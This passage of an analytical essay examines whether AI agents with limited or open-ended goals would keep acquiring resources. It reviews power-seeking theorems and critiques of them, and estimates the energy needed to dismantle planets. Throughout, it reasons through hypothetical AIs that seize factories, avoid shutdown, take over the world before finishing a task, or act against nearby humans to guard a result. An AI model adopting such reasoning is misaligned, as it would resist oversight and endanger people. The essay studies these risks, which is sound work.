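The machine also has less to lose than the picker, which held back because it might lose a harvest that it almost certainly had. Suppose the machine's only goal is to have made a million paperclips at some time. If it has made them, nothing can change that afterwards, even if angry neighbours melt them all down. Retaliation can hurt the machine only by preventing a repair, which matters only if it has failed without knowing it. The 10^−6 chance that it has failed now multiplies the possible losses as well as the possible gains, so it cancels out. The machine should seize the factories if this makes a repair more likely than less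 drastic checks would, no matter how sure it is that no repair is needed.

Over-verification is therefore most plausible when an agent can always repair a failure and its successes are permanent. Many everyday requests have this form if taken literally, such as requests to deliver a parcel or prove a theorem.

### The quart of milk

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even randomly selected desires bias a rational agent towards choices that leave less to chance, which may be a reason to worry about agents that check and guard their results. But he has also given a counterexample to the idea that every goal calls for more resources. If an AI's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, it has no reason to improve its own thinking, develop new technology or stockpile materials first, because all of these would delay the delivery.

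This argument is convincing about what the AI would do before it delivers the milk. After the delivery, though, the need for speed no longer limits what the AI does, and a goal of delivering milk "as soon as possible" doesn't specify when to stop. The AI might then turn the Earth into computers to confirm that it really had delivered the milk. This couldn't undo a successful delivery, and if the delivery had somehow failed, a late quart would still be better than none.

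Even so, an AI that doubted it had delivered a carton of milk would have little reason to start by building planet-sized computers. Bringing a second quart would cover most of the risk that it had gone to the wrong house or picked up cream by mistake. It would dismantle the Earth only after many deliveries, when nearly all the remaining doubt was about its own senses, and only if it cared about nothing else.

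A fixed deadline changes the problem more than the request for speed does. If the goal is to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, then after ten minutes the AI has either succeeded or failed, and nothing it does later can change that. Ten minutes is also too little time to turn the Earth into anything else. The same reasoning applies to a machine that has to make a million paperclips today.

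The AI might keep acting because it doubts that the deadline has passed. Suppose it puts the chance of a failed delivery at 10^−6 and the chance that its clock is wrong, so that some of the ten minutes remain, at 10^−9. If the two errors are independent, the chance of both is 10^−15. An exact maximiser with nothing else at stake would act even on a chance this small. But acting would help only if a little time were left, so the best response is something quick, such as running back to the store. A twenty-year building project could help only if the clock were wrong by about twenty years, so doubt about the clock gives the AI very little reason to start a project on the scale of a planet.

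The two errors might not be independent, because an AI that hallucinated the delivery might also have hallucinated the passing of ten minutes. The chance of both errors could then be as high as 10^−9, a million times the earlier figure, and a thorough enough hallucination could involve years as easily as minutes. An AI that was still running after the deadline might also investigate whether physics allows it to influence the past, and it could use an unlimited amount of equipment for the research. Almost nobody would expect this to succeed, but if every other outcome is already settled, a 10^−30 chance of success is enough for the AI to prefer the research to stopping.

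A deadline therefore leaves so little incentive to keep acquiring that almost any other concern would outweigh it, even a faint preference for saving electricity. But an agent that maximised perfectly and had no other concern would still act on what was left. How reassuring a deadline is depends on whether anyone would build such an agent, which is a question about training and design.

Deadlines also have to be short. One like "by the end of the century" offers much less protection because it leaves the agent decades to act and repair its mistakes.

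### Tasks that repeat every year

There is an argument that a yearly task, unlike a single errand, removes the incentive to over-verify, even though it never ends. A machine that has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year could take over the Earth to recheck this year's total. But doing so might set off an unforeseen geological disaster, provoke people into fighting back, or even anger an all-powerful creator, if there is one. None of these may be likely, but after thousands of recounts each is more likely than a miscount, and any of them could prevent next year's production.

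The strawberry figures support this. At the earlier discount of 10% a season, an endless series of harvests is worth ten times the first one. A 10^−4 chance of ruining the whole series is an expected loss of 0.001 of a harvest, while checking this season's crates further gains less than 0.000001. The loss is about 1,000 times the gain, compared with 100 times for a single harvest.

But future harvests also give the picker something to protect. Suppose each season has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing because of drought or a breakdown, and a large reserve of water, parts and energy would reduce this to one in 10,000. Across a series worth ten harvests, the reserve adds an expected 10 × 0.0009 = 0.009 of a harvest. If seizing the material for it carries the same 10^−4 risk of ruining the series, the expected loss is still 0.001 of a harvest. This is less than the gain, so seizing the material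 serves the picker's goal. Repeating the task removes the reason to recount old berries, but because it adds this reason to acquire resources, it is a weaker safeguard than a single task with a short deadline.

| Goal | Can the agent lose a success later? | Can it repair a failure later? | Main reason to go on acquiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring a quart of milk as soon as possible | No | Yes, though late | To check the delivery, with little or nothing to lose |
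| Bring a quart of milk within ten minutes | No | Only until the ten minutes are up | Almost none |
| Make exactly ten million paperclips every year | Not for past years | Only until the year ends | To protect future production |
| Keep one car red for ever | Yes | Yes | To check the colour and defend it |

### Guarding the result

An AI can have a different reason to acquire resources if its goal is to keep the car red rather than just to paint it. Keeping the car red is a task with no end, so even if the AI is completely certain that the car is red today, it may still acquire resources in case something would change the color later.

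If the chance that something spoils the result is h every year, the result lasts 1/h years on average. Defences that reduce h from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 raise the average from 1,000 years to 10,000, a gain of 9,000. The next tenfold reduction adds 90,000 years. An agent that wants its result to last as many years as possible, and counts every year equally, therefore gains more from each tenfold reduction than from the one before.

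This doesn't happen with short tasks. If the crates have to stay safe only until a lorry comes on Friday, a good lock would soon make the remaining risk too small to be worth reducing. Cutting the chance of losing them from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 saves 0.0009 of a harvest on average, and the next tenfold reduction saves a tenth of that.

Most threats can be handled without a planet's worth of material, even if the result has to last much longer. Fences and a cold store protect against thieves and hail. To deflect an asteroid, an agent would need telescopes and a spacecraft. The ageing of the Sun would eventually threaten the farm, but an agent with a car could load the car into a spacecraft and leave. None of these threats grows stronger when the agent improves its defences, so some finite amount of equipment would reduce each of them to very little.

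A possible rival can keep an agent acquiring, because the defences the agent needs depend on what the rival has. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with something to protect until the end of time might gather matter in case distant aliens arrive millions of years from now. The AI has no idea how strong the aliens would be, so it can't know how much defence would be enough. Turning a second planet into defences would let it stop some attackers it otherwise couldn't.

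Bostrom thought that this process might go on indefinitely, since the effort needed to acquire more would keep falling along with the benefit. He also argued that an agent that discounts the future would not necessarily stop expanding. The resources that a probe launched 100 million years from now would bring back have almost no value to the agent today, but neither do the resources needed to launch it, since they would also be spent in the distant future. Discounting discourages an agent from using resources now for a distant benefit, such as a stockpile for the millionth harvest, but it does much less to stop an expansion in which each step soon yields the resources for the next.

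### When guarding creates the danger

Building up its defences may also put an agent in more danger. People, for example, would probably ignore a red car, but not a machine that was taking their planet apart to protect the car.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI might see humans as a threat even if they had no interest in its resources, especially because they could build a second superintelligence that did. A comment on *Superintelligence 12* applies similar reasoning to a machine meant to make ten paperclips and then shut down. Someone may interfere while it makes them, or defeat it if it tries to take over the world first. If interference is the greater risk, the machine takes over first. It then waits until the universe's usable energy begins to run low before making its ten paperclips in a factory surrounded by layers of armour. The plan works only because the machine has no deadline.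 Another commenter objected that a machine that understood property rights would know that people would want to switch it off for violating them, so it would respect them for a very long time. The reply was that it might respect them only until it was strong enough to win.

Whether an agent has reason to attack people depends on how long it must protect its result. Suppose people have a 10^−6 chance of ruining the result in each year that the agent leaves them alone, and attacking them carries a one-time 10^−4 risk of ruining it. The two risks are equal at about 100 years. Over a 50-day harvest, leaving people alone carries a risk of about 1.4 × 10^−7, roughly 700 times less than attacking them. Over a billion years, leaving them alone makes ruin almost certain. With these figures, a picker that has to protect one harvest should leave people alone, while an agent that has to protect a permanent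 result should act against the people nearby.

But the agent needn't attack them. The fair comparison is with the effective defence that takes the fewest resources, not with having no defence. An agent that cares about a car could seal it in a vault deep inside an asteroid that nobody has reason to visit. If there are hostile aliens, a small cold object might also escape their notice, while a ring of fortresses would not. A farm is harder to hide, since it needs sunlight and has to stay where it is.

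Large defences can also fail from the inside. Guarding a car with a planet's worth of equipment takes an enormous number of machines, any of which could malfunction or start pursuing its own goal. Bostrom made the related point that a "singleton", an agent without serious rivals, may prefer not to develop technologies that could threaten it from within if it isn't sure it will remain stable.

Nobody has worked out how these considerations balance. Bostrom said that an agent that can't rule out powerful rivals faces strategic questions that "we do not currently fully comprehend". But a defender has an open-ended use for planets only if its result has to last indefinitely and more matter keeps making that result safer. Hiding may often be a better plan than gathering more matter.

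### One unsatisfied goal

The last mechanism needs neither doubt nor danger. It is the case of the picker with a faint liking for iron, which turns to mining once the field is bare. Giving its preferences numerical weights shows how little the faintness matters. Let its utility be

U = 0.99H + 0.01G

where H is the fraction of this season's harvest that it has gathered. G rises in a straight line with the mass of planets that it has dismantled, and reaches 1 when it has dismantled all the planets of the Solar System. G has no upper limit, since there are planets around other stars.

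Once the harvest is complete, H stays at 1 whatever the picker does next. Its remaining plans differ only in G, so the plan with the highest G ranks first whether the weight on G is 0.01 or 0.0000001. The picker then behaves just like an agent that never cared about strawberries. Until the harvest is complete, it would probably leave Earth intact, because the farm is there.

The weights do matter while the two goals compete. If the picker could take every planet of the Solar System during the season, it would gain 0.01 from G. It would accept this only if the risk to the harvest was below about 1%, because a 1% chance of losing the whole harvest is an expected loss of 0.0099. If the 0.99 were instead assigned to a harvest from this farm every season forever, the picker would have a lasting reason to preserve the Earth, because the farm is there, but still no reason to spare Mars.

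Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the messier and more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one will be difficult or impossible to satisfy fully. For example, if an AI had 20 independent preferences, each with a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was open-ended would be 64%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how often training produces open-ended preferences or whether it produces them independently.

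### Preferences that count against dismantling

The same arithmetic can work in favour of the planets. If an AI has a great many preferences, some of them may be about leaving things as they are. People who value wildlife or unspoiled landscapes have preferences of this kind, and so might a machine. Let the picker's utility be

U = 0.98H + 0.01G + 0.01P

where P is 1 as long as the Earth is intact and 0 otherwise. The Earth has about 0.2% of the mass of the Solar System's planets, so dismantling it adds only about 0.00002 to the picker's utility. The loss of P costs 0.01, which is about 450 times as much. The picker would leave the Earth alone even if P had a far smaller weight. Jupiter gets no protection from P, and it makes up most of the mass that G rewards.

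Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, explain how wealth can lead people to act on weak preferences. They describe a planner who cares mostly about people who want cheap meat and only a little about animals. While her society is poor, she may allow factory farming. Once it is rich enough, she discourages the practice because she can afford to act on even a slight concern. If she didn't care about animals at all, she would never do so. In a rich enough world, how much she cares therefore matters less than whether she cares at all.

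The values that benefit are those Bostrom and his co-authors call resource-satiable. When such a value competes with an insatiable one for a very large stock of resources, it may need so small a share that it can be satisfied even if it has only a tiny weight. Keeping the Earth intact is resource-satiable, but dismantling as many planets as possible is not.

Bostrom and colleagues offer this as advice about how a good future should divide its wealth, not as a prediction that AI systems will be generous. They limit it to values that face no direct opposition and compete with stronger ones only for resources. That condition could easily fail. An AI that saw humans as a threat to its red car would have a reason to act against them however much spare iron there was.

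Timing may also be a problem. The Earth is a negligible part of everything an expanding AI might eventually reach, but at first it is nearly all the AI has. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even an AI that would be satisfied with a few solar systems would find it simplest to start by extracting the Earth's resources. Sparing the Earth would slow it down. This delay makes no difference in the formula above, because G counts only the final mass and Jupiter will still be there later. An impatient AI would lose more by waiting, so a weak preference for an intact Earth might not be enough to restrain it.

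Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar case by comparing AI systems to nation-states. A state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, partly because it may care at least modestly about the welfare of people in other countries. Likewise, AI systems may want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. The comparison is helpful for thinking about motives, but states also hold back because war is expensive and their enemies can retaliate. Their restraint is therefore only partly evidence of concern for foreigners, and a far stronger agent would not have those other reasons for restraint.

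The argument from one unsatisfied goal thus assumes something about the agent's other goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes more generally that arguments for power-seeking need more substantive assumptions about what artificial agents are like and what motivates them. An agent with one open-ended preference will keep acquiring only if its other preferences don't weigh strongly enough against doing so. Developers might influence this by deliberately meeting an AI's preferences that take few resources to satisfy, although nothing they provide could satisfy the open-ended one.

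But fewer preferences protect people than give an AI a reason to dismantle planets. Almost any open-ended preference would give it a reason, whether the preference is for iron, for computation or for copies of some pattern that no human would recognise. A preference that protects people has to be about people or what they need to live. An AI that preferred undisturbed craters, for example, might leave Mercury intact but still be willing to mine the places where people live. If each of the 20 preferences independently had only a 1% chance of protecting the Earth in a form that people could live on, the chance that at least one would do so is about 18%.

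## Whether most goals favour unlimited acquisition

In the examples so far, the goal was known and the question was what more resources would do for it. Several researchers have instead assumed almost nothing about the goal and asked what most goals have in common. If nearly all goals favoured unlimited acquisition, a goal that a farm could satisfy would be rare, and developers would have to take care to give an AI such a goal.

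In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument as the claim that almost any goal gives a superintelligent agent a reason to acquire "extreme levels" of physical resources. The argument needs the premise that acquiring so much would promote almost any goal, because a goal gives an agent reason to do only what would promote it. Wanting to stay dry, for example, doesn't give someone a reason to put up an umbrella full of holes. Sharadin examines two philosophical accounts of what it means to promote a goal and argues that neither supports the premise. Even if one did, an agent might have stronger reasons against acquiring so much.

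### Two rooms and a shutdown state

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper models an agent that moves among a finite set of states by taking an action at each step. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number, which is the reward the agent receives at each step it is in that state. The agent maximises its total reward over time, multiplying later rewards by a discount rate γ for each step of delay, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

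In the main example, the agent starts at a fork with three branches. The first leads to a large room with two positions, and the agent can stay in either for as long as it likes. The second leads to a small room, also with two positions, but the agent can stay in only one and must leave the other after a single step. The third is shutdown, a single state that the agent can never leave. The agent can't return to the fork from either room.

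Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take many possible reward functions R, work out the best the agent could do from a state s under each, and average the results:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the greatest total reward the agent can expect from s when its reward function is R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor in front converts the total into an amount per step.

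Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of such a number, because the agent receives the same reward for ever. The large room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. For a very patient agent, the small room has a power of 7/12, because the agent can occupy one of its positions only every other step.

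Under the same assumptions, if the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, the large room is best for 47% of reward functions, the small room for 29% and shutdown for 24%. Staying switched on is therefore best for about three-quarters of reward functions, although no single branch is best for more than half.

### What "most" means

Those percentages depend on drawing rewards evenly between 0 and 1, but the theorems do not. They take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every such family, at least as many versions fit it as contradict it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives the example of an agent whose reward is 3 for shutdown, 2 for each position in the small room and 1 for each position in the large room, so it chooses shutdown. Swapping the 3 with one of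 the 1s makes the large room best, and swapping it with one of the 2s makes the small room best.

The proof pairs goals. The large room contains a copy of the small one, because everything the agent can do in the small room has a counterpart in the large room, which also offers something more. If a reward function makes the small room strictly better, swapping the rewards of matching states makes the large room strictly better. Every goal that favours the small room therefore has its own partner that favours the large one, so goals favouring the small room cannot outnumber those favouring the large one. Turner and colleagues prove this for every discount rate whenever the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, provided the agent can reach the states involved only by making that choice.

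"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also proves a result with looser conditions for agents that care only about long-run average reward. If such an agent could stay for ever in any of several states, then for each of those states, most reward functions do not make it settle there. Shutdown is one such state, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, with the usual scoring removed, most reward functions favour steering away from a nearby ghost, because death leads to one final screen and survival leads to thousands of possible endings. The theorem also implies much less alarming behaviour, such as a robot usually not idling for ever in the exact centre of a room.

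### From options to resources

Turner and colleagues' model contains no matter or energy for the agent to gather, unlike Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of separate regions. They conjecture, extrapolating from their theorems, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They add that they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking power would disempower others.

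Proving the conjecture for planets would require showing that taking a planet leaves an agent with a copy of every option it would otherwise have had, plus some new ones. Gaining resources often has this effect, since people who come into money can usually still do whatever they could before. But taking things apart also destroys options. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it leaves fewer possibilities. The same may be true of dismantling a planet, since an agent that waits can still dismantle Mercury next year but couldn't easily put it back together afterwards. A preference for open options might therefore favour controlling a planet over dismantling it, at least until the agent needs the material or a rival threatens to take it.

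Seeking power can also delay an agent in reaching its goal. In another of their examples, one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with 2/3, yet the move towards less power is optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions. Power measures how well the agent could do on average across all goals, but most goals in this example can be reached sooner through the lower-power position. The quart of milk is an everyday example.

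A large majority of goals can also favour having more resources even when the resources improve the results very little. Suppose an agent can settle in any of 99 states without a planet's resources, or in any of 999 other states with them, and rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1. The best state is among the 999 for 91% of reward functions. But the best of 99 random numbers averages 0.99 and the best of 999 averages 0.999, so the planet adds only 0.009 on average. If trying to take the planet carried a 2% risk of shutdown, and shutdown also had a random reward, the average expected loss would be about 0.01, slightly more than the gain.

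### Desires drawn at random

Gallow approaches the problem without relabelling. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires give each way the world could turn out a random value, independent of the others. For any two actions in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. But when there are three or more actions, some are more likely than others to be the best, and Gallow finds three biases.

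One bias is towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose one action guarantees a single outcome and another spreads its probability evenly over four outcomes. The expected utility of the second action is an average of four random values, so it tends to be middling. If the values follow a normal distribution, the expected utility of the first action varies twice as widely, which makes that action more likely to be either the best or the worst available.

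In many decisions, Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires, because a future self with different desires might choose something she now ranks lower. Her remaining bias is towards choices that leave her more options later. If she can take today's prize or wait and choose one of nine others, waiting is better for nine-tenths of random desires, because today's prize is the best of the ten for only a tenth of them.

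Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving technology or even surviving. For example, suppose Sia can either stop in safety or play Russian roulette, and she gets to choose again only if she plays and survives. Her bias towards options that leave her more choices later makes her more likely to play. Gallow also warns that "more likely" needn't mean "likely". A person who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

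His result about pairs of actions also applies to pairs of whole plans if Sia commits herself to a plan at the start. But comparing plans two at a time can't refute instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what the best plans have in common. For example, a traveller with random desires might be able to walk to any of ten villages, or fetch a car and drive to any of 990 others. Any particular drive is as likely to be better than any particular walk as it is to be worse, but for 99% of the desires the traveller could have, the best plan begins with fetching the car.

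The bias towards later choices applies to this traveller because the car opens up more choices. It would not apply if the car also offered only ten villages, but ones much farther apart. Many people would still expect the car to be an advantage, since ten villages scattered across a country differ more than ten in one valley, and the best of a varied set is often better. In Gallow's model this advantage disappears, because even very similar outcomes have unrelated values. The car might also break down, so the bias against leaving things to chance counts against taking it. Gallow's results don't show which bias is stronger in such a decision, or in a decision about a planet.

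### What more power is worth to an agent

Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from it. His "random agent" maximises expected utility and prefers some outcomes to others, but we have no advance reason to expect it to prefer any particular outcome to another. If one position offers every distribution that a second position offers, and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. It is practically certain to do so if the first position also lets it take any distribution available from the second and move a little probability from any outcome to any other.

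All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to fitting this last description, although Tarsney admits that treating them as useful for every goal idealises a good deal. This is the best support these general theorems give to resource acquisition, but it applies only if the agent can't already make anything certain. If two robots could guarantee the harvest, more resources could not make the picker's success any more likely, and the result would not apply. If the robots leave even a one-in-a-million doubt, it does apply, and the picker prefers more resources, but only if getting them carries a risk smaller than that doubt.

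Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can always predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, which leaves each of the others at 1/12.

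| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can promote one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy to please": one outcome is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| "Hard to please": one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

We therefore need to know something about an agent's goal to predict which position it will prefer. The goal also affects how much the agent gains from a planet. In the earlier example with 99 states and 999 others, if only one of the 1,098 states has any value, the planet raises the agent's chance of being able to reach it from 9% to 91%. If only one state is bad, the planet adds nothing, because the agent already has at least 98 perfect states to choose from without it.

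Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting how agents behave when they have a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let them bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most expected-utility maximisers would find such power tempting unless they had to give up a great deal to get it or their prospects without it were already very good, as the picker's are. Where many powerful agents compete and none can hope for such power, the theorems might be of relatively little use in predicting what an agent would do.

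### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

Thorstad separates what would help an agent from what it is likely to pursue, and also asks how far it would go. The argument for catastrophe depends on the stronger claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people try to rule the world, partly because most don't find the prospect appealing.

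He argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems do not establish the catastrophic claim. A tendency to avoid shutdown might explain how an agent that already wanted to take over would resist people who tried to stop it, but not why it would want to take over. Power in their sense is also compatible with harmless aims. For example, an agent that wants to save whales seeks power by putting itself in a better position to save them.

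Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states. The agent can move between any two of them but can never leave. Each state could stand for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem most reward functions favour going there. If the agent must choose between a Dreamland of 98 states and the large room, which has two states, Dreamland is best in the long run for 98% of random reward functions.

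He considers two replies his opponents could make. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that an intelligent agent would see that the states in Dreamland are similar and would value them similarly. He has some sympathy with this second reply, but it abandons the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

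Both replies can be taken further. An agent that counted sheep in Dreamland would be safe but useless, so developers would try to give it a goal that nothing there could satisfy, such as producing a real harvest. And instead of counting states, opponents could count the differences that an agent might plausibly care about, since the outside world has many more of these than Dreamland. This might restore the conclusion about shutdown, but only by assuming something about what agents care about, and the theorems were appealing because they seemed to need no such assumption.

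Thorstad also objects that agents act on the values they have, not on relabelled versions that assign the same numbers to different actions. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to the list, most relabelled versions of his values would favour crime, but this would hardly make him more likely to be a criminal, because his values weren't chosen at random. Turner and colleagues accept that some versions of a goal are more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

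### The farm and the collector

Relabelling can turn a goal confined to one farm into one that also depends on the rest of the planet. Suppose the crates can be full or empty, and the planet can be intact, half dismantled or gone, which makes six states. The picker gives 1 to the three states with full crates and 0 to the others, so its goal doesn't depend on the planet. There are 20 ways to assign three 1s and three 0s to the six states, and in 18 of them the values depend on the planet's condition. The two exceptions are the picker's own goal and the one that rewards empty crates instead. A result that holds for most relabelled versions of the picker's goal therefore need not hold for the picker.

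Even so, if the planet is intact at the start and the agent can reach every state, only four of the 20 versions require it to dismantle anything. In the other 16, it can get the full reward without touching the planet. If only one of the six states had any value, the agent would have to start dismantling in four of the six versions. The share of goals that require dismantling a planet therefore depends heavily on how few states each goal rewards, and the picker's goal doesn't favour any particular state of the world beyond its farm.

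The strawberry-picking AI has a reason to avoid shutdown during the harvest, because it can't pick while it is switched off. Once the crates are full, if nothing threatens them, its only reason to avoid shutdown is to deal with its remaining doubts.

The collector wants planets regardless of what most other goals favour. Tarsney's result suggests that it would also want energy, computing power and anything else that made it better at collecting. It is very hard to satisfy because it can always imagine holding more, so its prospects without these things would rarely be good enough to make it stop. But whether it would dismantle the planets depends on what its goal counts as collecting. It could leave Jupiter intact if controlling a planet is enough, but it would have to dismantle the planet if only refined material in a store counts.

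## The energy, time and gain involved in taking a planet apart

### What counts as having a planet

The collector might define its resources as everything it controls, everything it has stored, or only the matter and energy it can use.

If the collector needs only control, Jupiter belongs to it once nobody else can use it. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper on how a civilisation could spread between galaxies, describes a similar case. A civilisation with no wish to use the universe might still send "police probes" everywhere to stop others from using it, and the probes could stay unobtrusive for as long as they lasted. A collector like this could control the Solar System and leave most of its planets intact. It would still need material for its guards, and if it expected strong rivals, it might use up Mercury to hold the rest. People on Earth would lose control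 of their planet but might survive.

If the collector counts tonnes in store, a planet is already a kind of store. Gravity holds the Earth's 6 × 10^24 kg of rock and iron together, and moving it all into warehouses would take a great deal of energy without adding a kilogram. The collector would have to do this only if refined iron counts towards its goal and iron ore doesn't. If all mass counts, it would save more mass by dealing with the Sun, which turns about four million tonnes of matter into light every second. Even that loss is slow, since the Sun takes about 2.5 million years to lose as much mass as Mercury contains.

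Usable energy gives the collector a much stronger reason to dismantle planets, because nearly all of a planet's matter lies below the surface, where sunlight can't reach it. If a machine turned half of Mercury into sheets half a millimetre thick, the sheets could surround the Sun at Mercury's distance and catch about two billion times as much light as the planet does now. Any agent with an open-ended use for energy has the same reason, including the paperclip maker, which doesn't value resources for their own sake. The remaining question is whether the gain justifies the energy and time required.

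### The energy needed

To dismantle a planet, an agent has to lift every kilogram of it far enough that it doesn't fall back. The least energy that can do this is the planet's gravitational binding energy. Imagine peeling a uniform sphere of mass M and radius R one thin layer at a time. When the part still standing has radius r and mass m, lifting away a layer of mass dm takes Gm dm/r, where G is the gravitational constant. Adding up the layers from the surface to the centre gives

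E = 3GM²/5R

With M = 5.97 × 10^24 kg and R = 6.37 × 10^6 m, this comes to 2.2 × 10^32 joules for the Earth. The true figure is about 10% higher, because the Earth is densest at its centre. The table compares four bodies, using the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts and the 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight the Earth intercepts.

| Body | Energy to pull it apart | Energy per kilogram | Time at the Sun's full output | Time using only the sunlight that reaches the Earth |
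|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 7.5 × 10^25 J | 0.08 million J | 0.2 seconds | 14 years |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10^30 J | 5.4 million J | 80 minutes | 340,000 years |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10^32 J | 38 million J | About a week | About 40 million years |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10^36 J | 1,100 million J | 170 years | 380 billion years |

An agent that had only the sunlight falling on the Earth could not take the Earth apart in any period that matters to people. To do it quickly, the agent would need a large share of the Sun's output or an equally powerful source, such as nuclear fusion. Fusing a few millionths of Jupiter's mass would release enough energy to disperse the rest of the planet, if anyone could build the reactors. Collecting the Sun's output is closer to known engineering, but the collectors need so much material that the obvious place to get it is a planet.

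### A scheme for dismantling Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg avoid this circle by starting small and letting the project grow. In their method, which they call exploratory engineering, they ask what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, including self-reproduction and intelligence, and that machines can take over any task that can be done.

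Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power a mine and an electromagnetic launcher, which throws the rock into space. Factories turn the rock into solar collectors, made of mirrors and generators, which orbit the Sun and beam energy back to Mercury to power more mining. The plan assumes that a third of the sunlight striking a collector arrives at Mercury as useful power. A tenth of that power is used to lift material, and the rest is used to break chemical bonds and process material, or is wasted. The plan also assumes that half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors, and that it takes five years to turn a load of rock into working collectors in the right orbit.

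In the first cycle, a square kilometre of collectors in full sunlight at Mercury's distance receives about 9 billion watts. A third of this is 3 billion watts, of which a tenth, 300 million, is available for lifting. Getting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, so the launcher lifts about 34 kg a second, or 5 billion kg in five years. Half of this becomes collectors, which at 3.9 kg per square metre cover nearly 700 square kilometres. Power therefore rises almost 700-fold over the next five years of mining.

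In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. The growth is so steep that changing the assumptions affects the total time less than one might expect. If each load took 50 years to process instead of five, the job would take between two and three centuries. The energy spent is also small beside the return, so the project would be what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch". If a tenth of the energy supplied goes into lifting material, the whole job takes about 1.8 × 10^31 joules, which the finished swarm of collectors would deliver in less than two days.

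The 31 years start when the first panels, mine and factory are already working, so they exclude the time needed to invent the equipment and get it to Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg think no fundamental technical barrier would stop a major government from setting up a small mining operation there. Their scheme's boldest assumption is that such an operation could be fully automated, because the machines would have to make and repair all their own parts millions of kilometres from any other industry. Armstrong and Sandberg also list difficulties that change as the work goes on: the outer rock contains less iron than the core, later collectors have to avoid earlier ones, and the core has to be cooled before machines can mine it.

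### The problem of heat

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, identifies heat as a more serious difficulty. Near the end of the scheme, the collectors send a large part of the Sun's output to one small planet. Much of this energy turns into heat, which can leave only by radiation. If Mercury had to radiate the Sun's entire output, its surface would settle at about 97,000 K. No known material stays solid much above 4,000 K, and most of Mercury's rock melts at around 2,000 K.

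Radiation therefore limits how fast the work can go. Suppose each joule of lifting puts one joule of heat into the ground. If the surface stays at 4,000 K, the planet radiates about 1.1 × 10^21 watts, and dismantling it takes about 50 years. At 2,000 K it takes about 840 years, and at 1,000 K about 13,000. These times are all too short by about two-fifths, because the planet's surface shrinks as the work goes on. In Armstrong and Sandberg's energy budget, nine joules go elsewhere for each joule of lifting. If all nine became heat on Mercury, dismantling would take nine times as long at each temperature.

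An agent could avoid some of this by processing the rock in orbit. The post also suggests throwing rock only a few hundred metres up, where a passing cup-shaped spacecraft would catch it and carry off most of the collision's heat. Nobody has worked out whether such a cup would survive. Even with very good machines, centuries seem a safer estimate than 31 years for taking apart the whole planet.

### Whether the agent needs a whole planet

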